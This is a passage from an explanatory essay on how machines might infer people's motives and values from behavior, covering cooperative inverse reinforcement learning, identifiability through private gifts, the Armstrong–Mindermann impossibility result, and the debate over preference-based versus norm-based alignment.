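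In both forms, the machine watches somebody who acts as if it were not there. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out two problems with this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A machine that copied the reward function of a person making coffee would try to get coffee for itself instead of helping the person get some. And somebody who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because they never show where the spare beans are.

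"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game with two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the human's reward. Only the human knows the reward, which gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. In the paper's example, the human wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human can make two items, and then the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

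Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that the human values the two about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gives up 0.04 at first and gains 3.2 from the robot's choice.

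People seem to teach in this way without instruction. In an experiment reported in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), participants prepared recipes with a robot and succeeded more often when it assumed they were cooperating with it than when it assumed they were acting alone. Many said they had behaved similarly in both cases, for example by choosing ingredients that would quickly rule out the wrong recipes, so the robot apparently inferred more from the same behavior when it assumed cooperation.

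The game is much better suited to a machine that helps its own user than to one that judges other people's ethics, because a person who wants to look generous has no reason to help the machine infer their true motives.

### What the approach has going for it

Such a machine could learn from little data because its model already contains much of the structure that other methods have to learn. For example, six principles can replace hundreds of separate attitudes towards individual people.

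de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, extends this argument to values that a person has never acted on. Almost everybody values not having a scorpion in the bedroom, although few have had a chance to show it. An observer can infer this value from others, such as the wish to stay healthy. In de Font-Reaulx's proposal, the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person values.

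His example is Miriam, who gets a flu shot. Suppose she believes the shot lowers her risk of flu from 0.10 to 0.04, and she has no other reason to want it. If she accepts an inconvenience of 3 to get it, she must count the flu as at least 50 worse than staying well, since 0.06 × 50 = 3. An observer can then predict her attitude to other ways of avoiding flu. A standard reward function could represent that she values the shot, but not that she values it because of the flu. This distinction matters in ethics when circumstances change. For example, someone who supports a rule only because it protects children should stop supporting it where it endangers them.

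De Font-Reaulx thinks this could largely solve the problem of predicting values from a limited sample. That seems too optimistic for moral values, because the inference depends on knowing the person's beliefs and cannot reveal a basic value that has not yet influenced anything the observer knows about.

People can also read the weights, so if a machine's estimate puts 0.40 on kin and 0.05 on everyone else, they can dispute and correct it. The posterior also shows how uncertain the estimate is, which gives the machine a way to decide when to ask. Suppose it is about to send a donation for somebody who may or may not want their name on it. The right choice is worth 10, the wrong one 0, and asking first subtracts 1. If each answer has a probability of 0.50, guessing is worth 5 on average and asking is worth 9. Asking is better unless one answer has a probability of at least 0.90.

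### Public and private gifts

All these advantages depend on identifiability, which is whether the available observations could single out one of the explanations considered. Suppose a donor is either an altruist or a reputation-seeker, and the machine assigns the two equal prior probability. Both types give with probability 0.9 when others are watching. In private, the altruist still gives with probability 0.9, but the reputation-seeker gives with probability only 0.1.

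The machine observes ten public gifts. Each is equally probable under altruism and reputation-seeking, so the odds between the two motives are still 1:1 and would remain so after a thousand more. One private gift makes the odds 9:1 in favor of altruism, and one private refusal makes them 9:1 in favor of reputation-seeking.

A third possible donor follows the rule of giving whenever a collector asks. This donor also gives in private, so private gifts alone cannot distinguish the rule-follower from the altruist. The machine needs cases where following the rule and meeting the recipient's needs require different actions.

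| Situation | P(gift), altruist | P(gift), reputation-seeker | P(gift), rule-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, a collector asks, the money is needed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Private, a collector asks, the money is needed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Private, nobody asks, the money is needed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Private, a collector asks, the money would do no good | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the three types are equally likely at first, a private gift to a collector who needs the money raises the probabilities of the altruist and the rule-follower to 0.47 each and lowers that of the reputation-seeker to 0.05. The altruist's probability rises to 0.89 if the donor then gives in private without being asked, and the rule-follower's rises to 0.89 if the donor instead gives to a collector who has no use for the money. This last gift is evidence about the donor's motive only if the donor knows that the money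 would do no good.

Mathematical results on inverse reinforcement learning generalize this point. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behavior in one environment is consistent with a family of reward functions, however much data there is. These functions distribute reward differently among the steps of a plan but agree on which plan is best. Suppose a woman who doesn't discount delayed rewards walks to a donation box and puts money in. The donation may be worth 10 to her and the walk nothing. Or arriving at the box may be worth 10, the donation nothing, and turning back −10. Both accounts predict the same behavior, but only the first involves any interest in donating.

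The accounts predict different actions if somebody seals the box and she knows it. She stays at home if she values the donation, but still makes the trip if she values arriving. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. The private gift works in a similar way because it removes applause as a consequence of giving.

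Inferring motives is also harder because donors and audiences respond to each other. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that it can be impossible to recover a player's reward exactly from observing only one fixed pair of strategies. Its method instead infers a reward that leads to approximately the same strategic behavior. Such a reward is enough to predict what a donor will do, but two motives that produce the same behavior may still differ ethically.

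### Strange values or poor choices

The proof about two environments assumes that the observer knows how well the agent chooses. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

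Without further assumptions, a machine cannot infer ethical motivation from behavior. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function, if only one that ignores the reward. More observations do not help, because even a machine that could predict every action perfectly could not rule out any reward function. Whatever the machine did on the person's behalf, its regret under some possible reward function would be at least half the maximum possible.

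In the first example of helping, an agent with w = 1 and β = 1 gained a utility of 2 from helping, so it helped with a probability of 0.88 under the softmax rule. If the signs of the utility and β are both reversed, the agent assigns helping a utility of −2 and has β = −1, so it tends to choose what it likes least. The rule multiplies utility by β, so the probability of helping is still 0.88. No record of choices can distinguish a kind, fairly competent agent from one that wants everyone to lose but tends to choose against that aim. Only the requirement that β be positive rules out the second agent.

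Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with such problems, does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Several absurd explanations, such as that a person values nothing and just happens to act this way, are about as short as any explanation can be. A reversed planner with a reversed reward takes hardly more code than the sensible pair. The sensible pair is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue this last point informally but prove the others for any reasonable programming language.

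The machine therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a roughly rational choice or a plausible value, which they call normative assumptions. They compare this to Hume's point that no description of what is implies what ought to be. People often agree about one another's motives and mistakes, so people must already share such assumptions.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make as few assumptions as possible. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the machine knows the reward in some of the tasks. They then trained a neural network to model how simulated people plan when they have biases such as short-sightedness. This method sometimes inferred rewards better than one that assumed the wrong bias. But the network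 planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

Another approach is to specify the mistakes people are likely to make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers preferences, false beliefs and a bias towards immediate rewards together, and compares the results with people's explanations of the same behavior. When only a few actions are observed, several explanations often fit, and the model reproduces the range that people offer.

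Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest a more general assumption, that people make sensible use of limited time and memory. This would favor a forgetful but kind agent over one that always defeats its own cruel purposes, and they think it may avoid the impossibility result. Armstrong and Mindermann had objected to a similar idea because it is extremely hard to apply and roughly equates human goals with what evolution selects for. Their objection is strongest against explanations that appeal to our ancestors' environment, and an assumption about limited planning alone needs no such appeal. But this is still an assumption about people, so it accepts the proof's main conclusion that some such assumption is needed.

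*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of human choice can produce a large error in the inferred reward. But under further conditions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In the paper's experiments, inferences consistently improved as the model came closer to real behavior. A machine with a good but imperfect model may therefore infer rewards well in practice, though there is no general guarantee that it will.

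### A good model of observers may be a poor model of agents

The models in this report are one source of normative assumptions, since they describe what people assume when they interpret one another. But a machine that used them would also learn people's mistakes. The students in the dictator game, for example, expected others to mind falling behind more than getting ahead, when the reverse was true. A machine that used their expectations as its prior would start with the same mistaken view of the average person.

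A correlation of 0.97 with human judgments supports the claim that a machine would suspect the same people we do. This is useful if the machine has to anticipate how an action will look, as a mediator does, but it doesn't show that the machine can judge whether somebody can be trusted with an elderly relative's money. For that, researchers should fit the forward model to what agents do and test it on their choices in new situations, especially private ones.

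Even this tests predictions rather than motives. *Human irrationality* (2021) explains that experimenters can't check an inferred reward against the real one, because they would have to learn what people value by interpreting their behavior or their reports, and both depend on assumptions about how people go wrong. The paper therefore uses simulated people whose rewards are known. Simulations can show that a method fails, but success in a simulation is evidence about real people only to the extent that they resemble the simulated ones.

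### Missing motives and acting for show

The true motive may also be missing from the machine's list, as spite was at first in the example of helping. Suppose the donor is a reputation-seeker, but the list contains only an altruist, who gives with a probability of 0.9 both in public and in private, and an indifferent person, who gives with a probability of 0.1 in both settings. The machine observes 12 public gifts and 10 private refusals. Each gift multiplies the odds of altruism by 9 and each refusal divides them by 9, so even odds become 81:1. The machine therefore assigns a probability of about 99 per cent to altruism, although the donor has never given in private.

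The likelihoods reveal this problem, but the posterior does not. The altruist hypothesis assigns this exact sequence a probability of about 3 in 100 billion. An altruist would typically give about 20 times in 22 choices, and any exact sequence with 20 gifts and two refusals has a probability of about 1 in 800 under that hypothesis. A machine should therefore check how well its best explanation fits the choices, as well as how much more probable it is than the others. A poor fit would be a reason to look for a new motive, but it would not identify that motive.

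Experiments designed to isolate one kind of motive make such omissions more likely. Stanley and colleagues set aside reputation, reciprocity, self-image and social norms to study how people value outcomes. This is sensible in a laboratory, but a machine that considered only the motives in their game would misread anyone who gives in order to be seen giving.

A donor who knows that the machine keeps records may not regard any gift as private. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a reputation-seeker expects the record to become public. The probability that this donor gives in "private" is then 0.5 instead of 0.1. One such gift raises the machine's belief in altruism from 0.50 to only 0.64. If the donor is certain of being watched, the gift provides no evidence of altruism. Observing donors secretly would restore the evidence, but spying on people is a serious wrong in itself.

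Asking the donor does not solve the problem either, because an altruist and a reputation-seeker would both say that they give in private. The machine learns from the answer only to the extent that a reputation-seeker is less likely than an altruist to say this. The cooperative game avoids this problem because the human loses by misleading the robot.

### Judging motives without a planning model

A different kind of machine could learn to recognize motives directly from examples. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (Starace and Soule, 2025) tested this by having a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, play 36 characters in a grid world. Each character combined one of four drives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, ranging from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil". Neural networks then learned to identify both drive and outlook from over a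 million recorded steps of the characters' behavior.

The networks identified a character's drive 98 to 100 per cent of the time, but the best of them identified the moral outlook only 34 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by guessing. They recognized evil characters 43 per cent of the time and good ones about 31 per cent. Starace and Soule attribute the lower accuracy on moral outlook to the ambiguity of moral behavior. A character that helps another may be altruistic, may expect a favor in return or may want an ally, whereas a desire for wealth shows in almost everything a character does.

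The 34 per cent figure probably overstates the difficulty, because the characters did not always act on their outlooks. In one episode, a "chaotic evil" character offered power over helpless prisoners reported the abuse to the authorities. Starace and Soule suspect that the language model's safety training made its evil characters behave too well. If so, their behavior lacked some of the information needed to infer their outlooks. The classifiers also did worse on characters played by other language models, so they had partly learned one model's style of role-playing.

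A general language model needs neither such training nor a list of motives. It can read about a situation nobody anticipated and suggest explanations that a programmer would have left out, such as guilt over an old debt. But its answer comes without weights that a person can inspect, and a stated confidence of 90 per cent need not result from comparing how well the alternatives explain the act. (The hybrids described earlier try to combine the language model's breadth with an explicit calculation.)

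*Reading the Room* provides some evidence about what language models miss. Its newcomer, a small model, had to work out a group's hidden norm to see the other members' answers. A memory of the last ten debates was not enough, even with help from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet. Adding a separate component to infer the norm helped considerably, but the newcomer still copied the irrelevant habits described earlier, even when copying was penalized and even in a version that tracked what each member seemed to believe. Children, by contrast, copy pointless actions less when the actions have a downside or another explanation.

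The experiment concerns norms, and following a norm is a different task from explaining why somebody gave money. So is answering the belief questions on which recent language models have come closer to human scores. A direct comparison would give a language model and an inverse planning model the same public record of real donors and score how well each predicts what the donors did in private. It should include donors whose motives are missing from the planning model's list, since a language model ought to have its greatest advantage there.

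### From inferred values to adopted ones

Suppose a hiring assistant correctly infers that a manager puts a weight of 0.40 on kin. It can predict that the manager will favor a nephew, but that does not give it a reason to rank the nephew first. People often adopt the values of those they love, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call external alignment. A machine built to do the same would adopt the values of whichever people its designers chose.

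Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid direct copying by giving the robot the fixed aim of maximizing the human's reward. But a robot with this aim would still help the manager hire the nephew. De Font-Reaulx raises a related problem about a person who smokes only because they wrongly believe it is harmless. A machine could serve the wish they have or the one they would have if they knew the facts. Inverse planning can estimate both wishes, but it can't determine which one the machine should serve.

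Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that a machine should aim to satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everybody's combined. They call this idea, together with the theory of rational choice behind it, preferentism. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a machine given only somebody's preferences cannot work out how they extend to a new case. Some values also can't be compared. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may find that neither option is better and that the two aren't equally good either. A utility function would still have to rank one above the other or treat them as equal.

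Preferences also change and depend on other people. Recursive utility captures part of this dependence, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it as a partial solution. However, it represents a parent's concern for a child in the same way as a preference shaped by an oppressive custom. To treat the two differently, a machine needs a standard that does not come from the preferences.

One proposal is that a machine should follow norms suited to its role, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. A good assistant, for instance, admits uncertainty about what its user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, and may refuse requests that would harm others. Preferences still matter as evidence about how to help, and in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, a single reward function may be good enough.

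The opposing view has a mathematical argument in its favor, Harsanyi's theorem of 1955. Suppose that every person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that the machine's do too, and that everybody has the same beliefs. Suppose also that the machine prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Its utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

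Anyone who rejects the sum has to reject one of these conditions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rationality requires the axioms, partly because the axioms rule out options that cannot be compared. The difference matters in practice when interests conflict. For example, an equally weighted sum favors a policy that gives nine people 1 each and takes 8 from a tenth, but the tenth person could reasonably refuse to agree to it.

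A defender of preferences can reply, with some justification, that negotiated norms also come from people's preferences about how machines should behave. But negotiation also lets people give reasons, and it protects those who would lose if preferences were simply added up. Its weakness is that the outcome depends on who takes part. *Position* (2026) also rejects preferentism but argues that people with seriously harmful values could write those values into the agreement. It proposes that developers first set a minimum standard that no negotiation can override, and accepts that this would exclude many preferences people have. The standard would protect the tenth person even in a hostile group, but somebody would still have to decide what it is.

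The dispute also concerns how to describe the current practice of training language models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this method to the economic theory that choices reveal preferences, and criticizes it for replacing values with preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead point out that the people comparing answers usually judge which is more helpful, harmless or truthful, so their choices are evidence about a standard for assistants, not about what they personally want.

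If that is right, inverse planning could help recover the standard behind raters' choices. A rater who prefers a blunt answer to a flattering one may value honesty, dislike long answers or be following the developer's instructions. Pairs of answers that vary honesty and length separately would help distinguish the first two explanations, and changing the instructions would help identify the third. Inverse planning would not settle whether assistants ought to meet that standard, because raters can agree on a bad one.
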